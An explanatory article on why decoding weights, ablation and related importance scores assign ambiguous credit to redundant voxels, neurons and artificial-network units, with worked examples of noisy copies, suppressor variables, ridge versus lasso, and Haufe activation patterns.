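# Why decoding and ablation give ambiguous credit to units that carry the same information

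## Units, signals and two ways of assigning credit

In neuroscience and in research on artificial neural networks, attribution means trying to work out which parts of a system are responsible for something the system does. A researcher may want to know which patch of visual cortex lets a person tell a cat from a dog, or which neurons in a language model make it write "an" rather than "a" before a vowel. Researchers mostly use two kinds of method. In decoding, the researcher fits a statistical model that predicts the stimulus from the activity of many parts, then looks at how heavily the model weights each part. In ablation, the researcher removes a part and measures how much worse the system performs. Either method gives a fairly clear answer when each part does something that no other part does. When several parts carry nearly the same signal, the two methods can give the same part very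 different scores, and even one method can score it differently depending on what else the researcher leaves in place.

### What counts as a unit

A unit is whatever receives the credit. In brain imaging it is usually a voxel, a small box of tissue, millimetres across, whose activity the scanner records as one number at each moment. The most common technique, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. According to the review *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, this signal mainly reflects the input to groups of neurons, and much less their output. Even a small voxel contains a great many neurons, so assigning credit to voxels is coarse. Other techniques can use smaller voxels. Griggs, Norman and colleagues (2025) imaged blood volume in monkeys with voxels of about 100 by 100 by 400 micrometres in *Functional ultrasound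 neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*.

When researchers record with electrodes, the unit can be a single neuron, and its activity is the number of spikes (electrical impulses) it fires in a short period. In an artificial network, a neuron is a number that the network computes from a weighted sum of earlier numbers. Larger units include attention heads, which pass information from one word position to another in a language model.

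None of these boundaries guarantees that a unit serves only one function. The scanner's grid sets a voxel's edges, for example. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) argues that a voxel often mixes several overlapping processes, and that the information useful for prediction is spread across many correlated voxels.

### Decoding, encoding and ablation

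A decoder is a model that predicts a stimulus, label or behaviour from the activity of many units. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the plainest case. A person in a scanner looks at a picture of a cat or a dog, and the scanner records a response $r_i$ from each voxel. A linear decoder answers "cat" if

$$w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n > \theta$$

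and "dog" otherwise. A fitting procedure chooses the weights $w_i$ and the threshold $\theta$ to get as many training trials right as possible, and the researcher then tests the decoder on trials it has not seen. If it beats chance there, the voxels contain information about which picture the person saw. That is a modest conclusion. With only one cat picture and one dog picture, a decoder would succeed even on signals from the retina, so a claim about cats and dogs as categories needs a test on new animals.

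Unlike a decoder, an encoding model predicts the activity of one unit from the stimulus. For example, it might predict a voxel's response to a photograph from features such as the photograph's brightness and whether it contains a face. Chen (2025) points out in *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels* that conventional encoding models treat voxels as independent outputs. Two voxels with identical responses therefore get identical encoding scores, and a researcher cannot tell from either score that the second voxel repeats the first.

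Ablation means removing a unit, or overwriting its activity, and measuring the change in the output. In the classic brain example, chemical lesions to the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to the direction of visual motion, specifically impair monkeys' perception of motion. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as evidence that the brain uses the area's signals. In an artificial network, one line of code can set a neuron's activity to zero, and the network is then run again with its parameters unchanged.

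"Ablation" can also refer to a weaker kind of test. *Neurons++* (2026) describes a system that uses fMRI signals to reconstruct what people saw, and its ablations mask whole groups of voxels before they reach the decoder. Because the viewer's brain stays intact, such a test can show what the decoder relies on, but not whether the brain relies on the same signals.

### Mutual information

Mutual information puts a number on how much one variable reveals about another. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable $x$ before anyone has looked:

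$$H(x) = -\sum_i p(x_i)\,\log_2 p(x_i)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The conditional entropy $H(x|y)$ is the average uncertainty about $x$ that remains once $y$ is known, and mutual information is the difference:

$$I(x;y) = H(x) - H(x|y)$$

Suppose pictures of cats and dogs appear equally often, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which animal is shown. A unit that is active for every cat and silent for every dog removes all of that uncertainty, so it carries one bit. If the unit follows this pattern on only nine trials in ten, with errors equally likely for cats and dogs, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and it carries 0.53 bits. A unit whose activity doesn't depend on the picture carries zero bits.

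Mutual information is symmetric, $I(x;y) = I(y;x)$, and it also applies to a pair of units. Two units are highly informative about each other when knowing the activity of one leaves little doubt about the activity of the other. Researchers usually measure correlation instead. For two units whose joint activity follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, or about 0.2 bits at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 bits at 0.9. For other distributions, correlation can mislead. Pohl and colleagues note that a U-shaped relation can have high mutual information and no correlation.

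Two units can carry information about each other without carrying any about the stimulus. If a person's head moves in the scanner, for example, the signals in two voxels may rise and fall together without revealing anything about cats. But if each unit alone is enough to identify the animal without error, each must also carry at least one bit of information about the other, because both contain the answer.

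What a second unit adds to a first is the conditional mutual information, here for stimulus $s$ and units $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$I(s;r_2|r_1) = H(s|r_1) - H(s|r_1,r_2)$$

If two units are exact copies, each adds no information once the other is known, however informative it is alone. A perfect cat detector scores one bit by itself and zero bits once its copy is known, even though the detector itself has not changed.

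### Why units so often share a signal

In fMRI, some of the sharing comes from blood flow. *The Effect of Spatial Smoothing on Representational Similarity* describes a vascular response that spreads over several millimetres, partly because veins carry oxygen-rich blood away from the active tissue and through its surroundings. *Size of the spatial correlation between ECoG and fMRI activity* points out that draining vessels blur the signal in this way even when the analyst adds no smoothing.

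Analysts usually smooth the data by replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average over its neighbourhood, which suppresses noise and makes some statistical tests valid. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* calculates how much this mixes signals between voxels. With a smoothing kernel only one voxel wide, the neighbours together contribute twice as much to the result as the voxel's own signal. With a kernel twice the voxel size, the minimum for a common significance test, more than 90% of the signal at a location comes from other voxels, so adjacent voxels hold nearly the same mixture.

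Not all of this is an artefact. Griggs and colleagues found contiguous patches of voxels in the monkeys' parietal cortex with very similar preferences for the direction of an eye movement. So a high correlation between neighbouring voxels may reflect a shared blood supply, shared processing or both, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

Neurons share signals because of how they are connected. *Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity and Random Inputs Shape Interspike Interval Regularity* lists common inputs, inputs from correlated sources, and direct connections among the causes of synchronous firing. Neurons with similar preferences also respond alike to the same stimuli, so they carry overlapping information even if their random fluctuations are independent. Often these fluctuations are correlated too, and neuroscientists call the correlation between two neurons' spike counts over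 repetitions of the same stimulus a noise correlation. Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015), in *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, examined 22,705 pairs of neurons in anaesthetised cats and found that noise correlation falls with distance and with difference in preferences, so it is highest between neurons that are already the hardest to tell apart.

The size of the unit matters too. *Visually Driven Neuropil Activity and Information Encoding in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* reports noise correlations of 0.6 to 0.85 between patches of neuropil, the tangle of fibres around the cell bodies, even for patches almost 200 micrometres apart. Correlations between single neurons were much lower. A plausible reason is that pooling many signals averages out what is unique to each and keeps what they share. If so, the problem should be worse for voxels than for neurons.

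Training can produce groups of artificial neurons that carry the same information. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) took trained image classifiers, kept a random subset of neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a layer of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, about 100 random neurons kept accuracy on the training images close to 100%. Beyond that point, the excess error on new images fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of neurons kept, just as the error of an average falls with repeated noisy measurements. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the layer splits into groups that hold the same information and differ only by independent noise. These groups appeared only in sufficiently wide networks, trained with a penalty on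 large weights until they made no errors on the training set. Language models also show some kind of redundancy. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any single neuron from a group of six that helps to produce "an" before a vowel barely alters the prediction.

### Four questions about one unit

The statement that a unit "matters" for telling cats from dogs can mean at least four things:

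- Does the unit carry the information?
- Does a decoder need the unit in order to predict the animal?
- Does the system itself use the unit's signal?
- Would the output change without the unit?

A unit carries information about the stimulus if its mutual information with the stimulus is positive. Whether decoding requires that unit depends on which other units the decoder includes. Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe that an informative voxel may get a weight of zero when other voxels suffice.

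Decoding information from a brain area does not establish that the brain uses it, because use is causal. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an area into which activity merely spills over from its neighbour. A decoder could read the stimulus from that area, even though nothing downstream depends on it. To show use, they look to interventions, such as experiments in which electrical stimulation of MT neurons biased a monkey's report of which way the dots were moving. Ablation is also an intervention, but it tests whether the output would change without a unit, which is a different question from whether the system uses that unit. When units are redundant, the system may use one of them and still produce the same output without it, because the others carry the same information.

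As an example, let $X$ be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, with each equally likely. Units A and B both copy $X$ exactly, and the system reports a cat if at least one of them is active. A third unit, C, also copies $X$ but has no connection to the output.

| Question | A (and likewise B) | C |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the information? | Yes, 1 bit | Yes, 1 bit |
| Needed by a decoder that can read the other copies? | No | No |
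| Used by the system? | Yes | No |
| Output changes if the unit falls silent? | No | No |

When A is silenced, B still triggers the report for every cat. If both are silenced, the system misses every cat, so it is wrong on half of all trials. A and C differ only in the row about use, and neither a decoder nor silencing either one alone would reveal the difference. Forcing each unit on would reveal it, because the system reports a cat on every trial when A is held at 1 but not when C is. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on the value the experimenter sets as well as on the unit.

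The effect of ablation depends just as much on the combining rule. If the rule changes from "or" to "and", so that the system reports a cat only when A and B are both active, silencing A alone abolishes every cat report. The two units carry the same information under both rules, so decoding them would give the same result.

The same ambiguity arises in real experiments. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating one readable unit in a language model shifts its next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and attributes this to redundancy rather than irrelevance. This number alone is consistent with either explanation, so the argument for redundancy has to rest on ablations of larger pieces.

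If A and B carry the same one-bit signal, scoring each on its own gives a total of two bits. Scoring each by what it adds to the other, or by the damage done when it alone is silenced, gives a total of zero, even though silencing both ruins the system. Real voxels and neurons are seldom exact copies, so each usually carries some information of its own besides the shared part, and some pairs also carry information that appears only when the two are read together. Any single score for a unit must count the shared part in full, leave it out, or divide it. The data do not determine which of these is right, so a researcher who reports that a unit is or is not important has already chosen one.

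## A worked example with two noisy copies of one signal

The cat detectors A and B were exact copies of a yes-or-no signal, so their scores were all or nothing. With two noisy copies of a graded signal, one unit can receive four very different scores, which we can derive with a little algebra.

### The model and its best decoder

Let $S$ be the signal, for example the brightness of a picture, on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Two units follow it, each with some noise of its own:

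$$X_1 = S + N_1, \qquad X_2 = S + N_2$$

The noise terms have mean 0 and variance 0.1 and are independent of each other and of $S$. Each unit therefore has variance 1.1, and the correlation between the two units is 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

A linear decoder estimates the signal as $\hat S = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. Its mean squared error is

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + 0.1\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

The first term grows as the sum of the weights moves away from 1, because the decoder then shrinks or exaggerates the signal. The second term is the variance of the weighted noise. Since the units are interchangeable, the best decoder gives both the same weight $w$, and minimising $(1-2w)^2 + 0.2w^2$ gives $w = 1/2.1$, or 0.476. This leaves an error of 0.048, so the decoder accounts for 0.952 of the variance of $S$. All the scores below are shares of that variance.

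The second copy helps because averaging reduces noise. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, showed this with two classes and two variables that separated them equally well, each with independent noise. Averaging the variables left the distance between the classes unchanged and cut the noise's standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so they concluded that such variables are not truly redundant. Averaging our $X_1$ and $X_2$ reduces the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.05.

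### Four scores for the same unit

The best decoder that uses only $X_1$ gives it a weight of 1/1.1 and accounts for 0.909 of the variance. This fraction is the unit's marginal importance. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for computing such scores, calls the procedure leave-one-covariate-in ("covariate" is the statistical term for a model input).

**Dropped, with a refitted readout.** The leave-one-out score, or LOCO (leave out covariates), is the loss of accuracy when a researcher drops one unit and fits the decoder again to the rest. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define it as a difference between two errors:

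$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(S-\hat S_{-j})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(S-\hat S)^2\big]$$

Here $\hat S$ is the best prediction from all the units, and $\hat S_{-j}$ is the best prediction from all except unit $j$. The error is 0.091 without $X_1$ and 0.048 with it, so the score is 0.043. This score is the unit's conditional importance, or how much it reduces the error once the other unit is known.

Now suppose the researcher sets $X_1$ to its mean, 0, and leaves the decoder unchanged. The estimate becomes $X_2/2.1$, and the error rises from 0.048 to 0.297, so the damage is 0.249.

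The two units together account for 0.952, and nothing distinguishes one from the other, so each could receive half, or 0.476. The Shapley value, which is the average amount a unit adds over all orders in which the units could be added, is also 0.476, because $X_1$ adds 0.909 if it comes first and 0.043 if it comes second. The decoder's weight is the same number, but only because each unit's covariance with $S$ is exactly 1 in this model.

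The highest score is 21 times the lowest, although all four describe the same unit and involve no estimation error.

As with the cat detectors, the leave-one-out scores do not add up to the effect of removing both units. They sum to 0.087, but removing both lowers performance by 0.952, about eleven times as much. If the researcher removes the units one at a time and refits after each removal, the first removal lowers performance by 0.043 and the second by 0.909, whichever unit goes first.

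With a fixed readout the shortfall is smaller. The two separate scores sum to 0.499, which is 0.454 less than the score for ablating both units together. This difference is an interaction, meaning the part of a joint ablation's effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. It comes from squaring the error. The decoder only adds, so setting both units to 0 changes its estimate by exactly the sum of the separate changes. But because the two units push the estimate in the same direction, losing both makes the error roughly twice as large as losing one, and the squared error roughly four times as large.

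The choice of scale also affects how redundant the second copy looks. If all the variables are Gaussian, $X_1$ alone carries 1.73 bits about $S$ and $X_2$ adds another 0.47 bits, an increase of 27%. In explained variance, the increase is less than 5%.

### Why refitting matters

When the researcher drops $X_1$ and refits, the weight on $X_2$ rises from 0.476 to 0.909. A fixed readout keeps the old weight, so its estimates are too small on almost every trial. The fixed-readout score of 0.249 therefore has two parts. Losing the information that only $X_1$ carried accounts for 0.043. The other 0.206, the only part that refitting removes, arises because the old weight on $X_2$ is wrong for a decoder with one unit.

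In a linear model the two scores have similar formulas. With a fixed readout, the score is the squared weight times the unit's variance:

$$w_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) = 0.227 \times 1.1 = 0.249$$

With a refitted readout, only the part of $X_1$ that the other unit cannot predict counts. *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping* (2024) gives the result for two inputs with correlation $\rho$:

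$$w_1^2\,(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) = 0.227 \times 0.174 \times 1.1 = 0.043$$

The two scores agree when the units are uncorrelated and differ more as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.909, the fixed-readout score is 5.8 times the refitted one. The same paper reports this pattern in simulations with neural networks and boosted decision trees, where dropping an input without refitting increasingly overestimated its conditional importance as the correlation rose. The larger score is an error if the researcher wants to measure conditional importance, but it is the relevant one for finding out how a particular trained network depends on a unit.

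The two procedures can also disagree about whether a unit matters at all. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues that, under mild assumptions, methods that alter the inputs of a fixed model give a positive score to any input the model uses. A model refitted without that input can get the same information from other inputs if they carry it, so the input's score can be zero.

The replacement value matters here too, as it did for the cat detectors. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, in a linear model, shuffling a unit's activity across trials does twice the expected damage of holding it at its mean. In this example, setting a unit to zero is the same as holding it at its mean, because its mean is zero. If its mean were 3, with the decoder's constant term adjusted to match, setting it to zero would raise the mean squared error by 2.29, more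 than twice the variance of $S$. Most of that damage would come from the shift in the mean rather than the loss of the signal.

Replacement also creates unusual inputs. In the intact system, $X_1$ and $X_2$ rarely differ by more than 1, but when $X_1$ is fixed at 0, the difference is as large as $X_2$. A linear decoder computes the same sum for these inputs, but flexible models have to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling one of them can create records of pregnant men, and the model then has to make predictions for them.

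### From two copies to ten

For $n$ copies with the same noise level, the best weight on each unit is $1/(n+0.1)$. Together the units account for $n/(n+0.1)$ of the variance, which is 0.990 for ten copies.

| Score | One of two copies | Sum over two | One of ten copies | Sum over ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 0.909 | 1.818 | 0.909 | 9.091 |
| Dropped, refitted readout | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
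| Set to its mean, fixed readout | 0.249 | 0.499 | 0.011 | 0.108 |
| Equal split | 0.476 | 0.952 | 0.099 | 0.990 |
| Removing all the units | | 0.952 | | 0.990 |

Only the equal split matches the cost of removing everything.

A unit's score when decoded alone does not depend on how many copies the researcher has recorded. Its equal share falls roughly as $1/n$, and both leave-one-out scores fall roughly as $1/n^2$. With ten copies, dropping one and refitting lowers the fraction of variance explained by about 0.001, which is too small to detect in most experiments. Dropping nine lowers it by a total of 0.081, and dropping the tenth then lowers it by another 0.909.

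So a researcher who tests ten such units one at a time and discards every unit that scores below 0.01 would discard all ten. This would be a mistake because each score applies to one unit while the other nine remain, not to the group as a whole.

The two halves of the table differ only in how many other units the decoder includes. In an experiment, that number may depend on where the electrodes happened to land or how finely the scanner divided the tissue.

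### When the copies are perfect

As the noise variance goes to zero, $X_1$ and $X_2$ become the same number on every trial. The score alone rises to 1, the refitted leave-one-out score falls to 0, and the equal split becomes 0.5. All three remain well defined, but the decoder's weights do not. With no noise, the error is simply

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2$$

and it is zero whenever the weights sum to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 decode perfectly, and so do 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. All these decoders give the same answer on every trial, so no amount of data can favour one over another.

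The fixed-readout score has the same problem. Holding $X_1$ at its mean leaves an error of $w_1^2$, so the unit scores 0.25 in the first decoder, 1 in the second and 9 in the third. If the weights are 0 and 1, it scores 0.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes two such functions of a pair of identical inputs. One returns the second input and the other returns the average of the two. The functions agree whenever the inputs are equal, as they always are in the data. If the first input were 2 and the second were 0, the first function would return 0 and the second would return 1. Someone who can set the inputs separately can therefore tell the functions apart in one trial. This is why the weights of an artificial network's own readout are not in doubt, since a researcher can look them up or test them, whereas the weights of a decoder fitted to recorded activity may be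 arbitrary.

A fitting program will still return some weights. If it penalises the sum of squared weights, it will return equal ones, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for any given total. Other programs divide the credit differently. Raskutti and colleagues point out that in a randomised ensemble of decision trees, some trees may split on one copy and some on the other, so the division of credit can reflect the tree-building procedure rather than the data.

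Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree with reporting a small number in such cases. They consider a linear model with $d$ identical inputs of variance 1, where the outcome depends on one of them with coefficient $\beta$. The leave-one-out score is 0 and the Shapley value is $\beta^2/d$, which is close to 0 when there are many copies. Either number could lead a reader to conclude that the input doesn't matter, even if $\beta$ is large. They would rather say that its importance cannot be estimated, though they accept that this is a matter of opinion. Their position is persuasive if the question is which input drives the outcome, but zero is the correct score if the question is whether the experimenter can do without one of the inputs.

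Nearly perfect copies behave almost like perfect ones. One division of the weights is best, but very different divisions decode almost as well. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from one unit to the other, starting from the best decoder, adds only $2v\delta^2$ to the error, where $v$ is the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.001, shifting all the weight onto one unit adds an error of about 0.0005 of the variance of $S$.

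### A different question for each score

Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ come from two electrodes in a patient's brain, and that a decoder uses them to move a cursor. If a surgeon can keep only one electrode, the relevant score is 0.909, which is what the decoder achieves with that electrode alone. Whether to implant the second electrode depends on the 0.043 it would add. If one electrode fails and its signal stays at its average value, the score falls by 0.249 until a technician recalibrates the decoder, after which the loss is 0.043. If two laboratories each supplied one electrode and agreed to divide the credit for the result, 0.476 each would be reasonable.

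Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, match scores to decisions in much the same way. They recommend the score alone for screening variables or judging a cheap measurement, the conditional score for deciding whether to collect one more measurement, and the Shapley value when correlated measurements capture the same thing and someone has to divide credit among them. Raskutti and colleagues likewise treat the various notions of importance as answers to different scientific questions rather than competing estimates of one quantity. Even simple models have many candidate measures. Groemping, in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R*, presents software with six for linear regression.

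The decoding weight is no truer a measure of importance than the other scores, because it depends just as much on the other units. The best weight for $X_1$ is 0.909 by itself, 0.476 alongside one copy and 0.099 alongside nine. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) calls the coefficient a natural measure in a linear model, because correlation between the inputs makes it harder to estimate without changing its value. The paper assumes that the outcome is a sum of the inputs with fixed coefficients, which describes a network's readout well but doesn't fit decoding, where the signal drives the units.

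All four numbers are correct, but each is easy to misread. For example, it would be wrong to conclude from the 0.043 that the unit carries little information, or from the 0.909 that the decoder would fail without it.

### Too little data is a separate problem

All the scores so far come from the exact distribution of the signal and the noise, as if the researcher had recorded infinitely many trials. Scores from real data are estimates, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen divide the gap between a true score and its estimate into two parts. Model error arises when the fitted model is not the best possible predictor, either because it has the wrong form or because it was fitted to a limited sample. Estimation error arises because the researcher evaluates the fitted model on a limited number of new trials.

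Model error can be large. In one simulation by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, pairs of variables affected the outcome only through their product, so the true score of each variable alone was exactly zero. Yet the absolute scores from three kinds of boosted trees summed, on average, to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the variance of the outcome. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen caution that this may be partly due to their procedure, which fitted single-variable models using settings tuned for all the variables.

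Correlation makes these errors worse. Suppose that the decoder has to predict a person's rating of the brightness, and that the rating equals $S$ plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The best weights stay the same. For $n$ trials, the standard error of one weight is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{error variance of the prediction}}{n \times \mathrm{Var}(X_1\,|\,X_2)}}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(X_1\,|\,X_2)$ is the variance of $X_1$ that remains once $X_2$ is known. With 100 trials and the original unit noise of 0.1, the weight is 0.48 with a standard error of 0.17. If the unit noise falls to 0.01, the units become better copies and the weight becomes 0.50 with a standard error of 0.50. The sum of the two weights is still precise, at 1.00 with a standard error of 0.07. A hundred trials are enough to show that the pair matters but not how to divide the weight within it.

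Correlated inputs can also make scores other than weights hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) tested confidence intervals for a type of Shapley value in simulated data where two inputs were strongly correlated. For those two inputs, the intervals contained the true value in only 77% and 70% of the runs. Intervals for a different score, which breaks the correlation between inputs, contained that score's true value at least 90% of the time. But the two scores measure different quantities. For one of the correlated inputs, the true value was 1.28 for the first score and exactly 0 for the second.

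More trials would narrow both sets of intervals and give precise estimates of the weights of imperfect copies. With 10,000 trials instead of 100, the standard error of 0.50 would shrink to 0.05. The four scores would remain just as far apart, because 0.909, 0.043, 0.249 and 0.476 are already the values that perfect estimation would give.

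## What a decoder reveals about individual voxels and neurons

A picture of the brain that colours each voxel by its decoder weight can mislead readers about which voxels carry information about the stimulus. When two units carry noisy copies of the same signal, the decoder splits the weight between them, so the map understates both. Other cases are more misleading, because a unit that carries no information about the stimulus can receive a large weight, and a unit that carries a lot can receive a weight of zero.

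### A voxel that only cancels noise

Suppose one voxel records the signal plus some noise, and a second records only the noise:

$$X_1 = S + N, \qquad X_2 = N$$

Suppose one voxel measures a signal plus noise, $S + N$, and a second measures only the noise, $N$, which might come from the person's breathing. $S$ and $N$ are independent, each with variance 1. The second voxel alone contains no information about $S$, but subtracting it from the first recovers $S$ exactly, so the best decoder has weights of 1 and −1. The two voxels are equally important if judged by the size of their weights.

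$X_1$ alone accounts for half the variance of $S$, $X_2$ alone accounts for none, and together they account for all of it. $X_2$ therefore has a marginal importance of 0 and a conditional importance of 0.5. The gain from adding $X_2$ is synergistic because it appears only when the decoder uses both voxels. The decoder needs $X_2$, but it would be a mistake to conclude that $X_2$ responds to the stimulus.

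Statisticians call a variable like $X_2$ a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes a general version in which the signal and the noise can reach the units at any strength. If the second voxel picks up the noise at a tenth of the strength, its weight must be −10 to cancel the same amount, so the weight gets larger as the voxel's response to the noise gets weaker. Rescaling every voxel to the same variance removes this effect, but the second voxel still gets a large weight despite carrying no signal, since the weights in the original example become 1.41 and −1.

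The sign of the weight doesn't identify the noise voxel either. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, which predicts behaviour from connections between brain areas, uses almost the same example to explain its method, but subtracts the noise from the first measurement, so both weights are +1.

How much this matters depends on how much of the noise the voxels share. Suppose the shared noise has variance $q$ and each voxel also has private noise with variance $v$. The weight on $X_2$ is then $-q/(q+v)$ times the weight on $X_1$. This factor is $-0.9$ when $q$ is nine times $v$, and $-0.1$ when $q$ is a ninth of $v$. The problem is especially likely with voxels, since blood flow, head movement and smoothing all spread the same fluctuations over many of them.

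### An informative voxel with no weight

For the opposite case, let $X_1$ be the signal plus noise of variance 0.1, as in the example with two copies. This time the second unit copies the first and adds noise of its own:

$$X_1 = S + N_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + M$$

This could happen if activity spills over from one voxel into its neighbour, or if one brain area passes its signal on to another. If $M$ also has variance 0.1, $X_2$ alone accounts for 0.833 of the variance of $S$, not much less than the 0.909 for $X_1$. Yet even with unlimited data, the best decoder gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.909 and $X_2$ a weight of exactly 0, because $X_1$ already contains all the information $X_2$ has about $S$.

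A decoder can also give a unit little weight because the unit's signal is ambiguous. Huth, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity*, scanned seven people while they watched two hours of film clips. They fitted decoders to 5,000 voxels per person to predict which objects and actions were on the screen. To show how hard decoding weights are to interpret, they mapped the weights for the category "person" in one participant and compared them with the weights of encoding models. Both gave high weight to two areas known to respond to faces. The encoding models also gave high weight to the extrastriate body area, which responds to the sight of bodies, but the decoder gave that area little weight.

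Someone with only the decoder's map might conclude that the body area carries no information about people, which earlier research contradicts. Huth and colleagues suggest that the decoder passed over the area because it responds to animals as well as people, whereas the face areas are more selective. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out that duplication also contributed. They advise against interpreting decoding weights directly and recommend using encoding models to study what an area represents.

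### How the fitting method divides the weight

Brain scans often yield thousands of voxels but far fewer trials, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which is called regularisation. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights and lasso penalises their absolute values:

$$\text{ridge: } \text{error} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{lasso: } \text{error} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

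The ridge penalty gave the two perfect copies equal weights. Lasso penalizes every split of a given total between them equally, as long as neither weight is negative, so the split depends on the fitting program.

When two units are nearly identical, lasso tends to keep one and drop the other. Suppose two units each have variance 1, correlate with each other at 0.99, and correlate with the signal at 0.91 and 0.90. The table gives the ridge solution with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ and the lasso solution with $\lambda = 0.2$.

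| Decoder | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.172 |
| Ridge | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.178 |
| Lasso | 0.81 | 0 | 0.182 |

The three decoders are almost equally accurate, but the lasso map makes one voxel look important and the other irrelevant. The lasso's choice between them depends on a difference of 0.01 in correlation, which could arise by chance in a sample of a hundred trials. If the correlations were 0.90 and 0.91 instead, the lasso weights would switch to 0 and 0.81, while the ridge weights would change only to 0.39 and 0.48.

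Ridge is more stable but also biased, because it divides a fixed total weight among all the copies of a signal. Suppose a decoder has to predict the sum of two independent signals, one carried by a hundred identical voxels and the other by a single voxel. With a light ridge penalty, each of the hundred gets a weight of about 0.01 and the single voxel gets about 1. The hundred voxels look faint on the map even though their signal matters just as much. Lasso would probably highlight only one or a few of them.

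Some fitting procedures act like ridge regression without an explicit penalty. Huth and colleagues started all weights at zero, adjusted them in small steps to reduce the error, and stopped when performance on held-out data no longer improved. Two identical inputs receive identical adjustments, so they end with equal weights.

Good decoding accuracy doesn't guarantee a good map. McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with synthetic images in which they had placed the activity themselves, and with scans of people doing various tasks. On the real scans, several types of model came close to the maximum possible accuracy, but their maps varied widely in how well they matched the expected pattern. The researchers' standard for a good map credits every location whose activity distinguishes one class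 from the others. A decoder that ignores a redundant location therefore scores worse, even if ignoring it doesn't reduce its accuracy. This standard is suitable for finding where the information is, but not for finding what the decoder uses.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a way to recover the first kind of map from a linear decoder in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). A decoder works backwards, from brain activity to the signal. They convert it into a forward model, which describes how strongly the decoded signal appears in each unit:

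$$A = \Sigma_x \, W \, \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$$

Here $W$ contains the decoder's weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the units, and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the decoder's outputs. The result, $A$, is called the activation pattern. For a decoder with one output $\hat S$, the formula reduces to a simple ratio for each unit:

$$a_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, \hat S)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat S)}$$

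This is the slope of a line that predicts the unit's activity from the decoder's output. In the noise-cancelling example, the output is exactly $S$, with variance 1, so the pattern is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The formula now gives zero to the voxel that records only noise. It also gives a nonzero value to the duplicate that the decoder ignored, as the table shows. "Alone" means the fraction of the signal's variance that the unit accounts for by itself.

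| Example | Unit | Alone | Decoder weight | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise cancelling | $X_1 = S + N$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| | $X_2 = N$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Duplicate with extra noise | $X_1 = S + N_1$ | 0.909 | 0.909 | 1.10 |
| | $X_2 = X_1 + M$ | 0.833 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Two equal copies | Either | 0.909 | 0.476 | 1.05 |
| Ten equal copies | Any | 0.909 | 0.099 | 1.01 |

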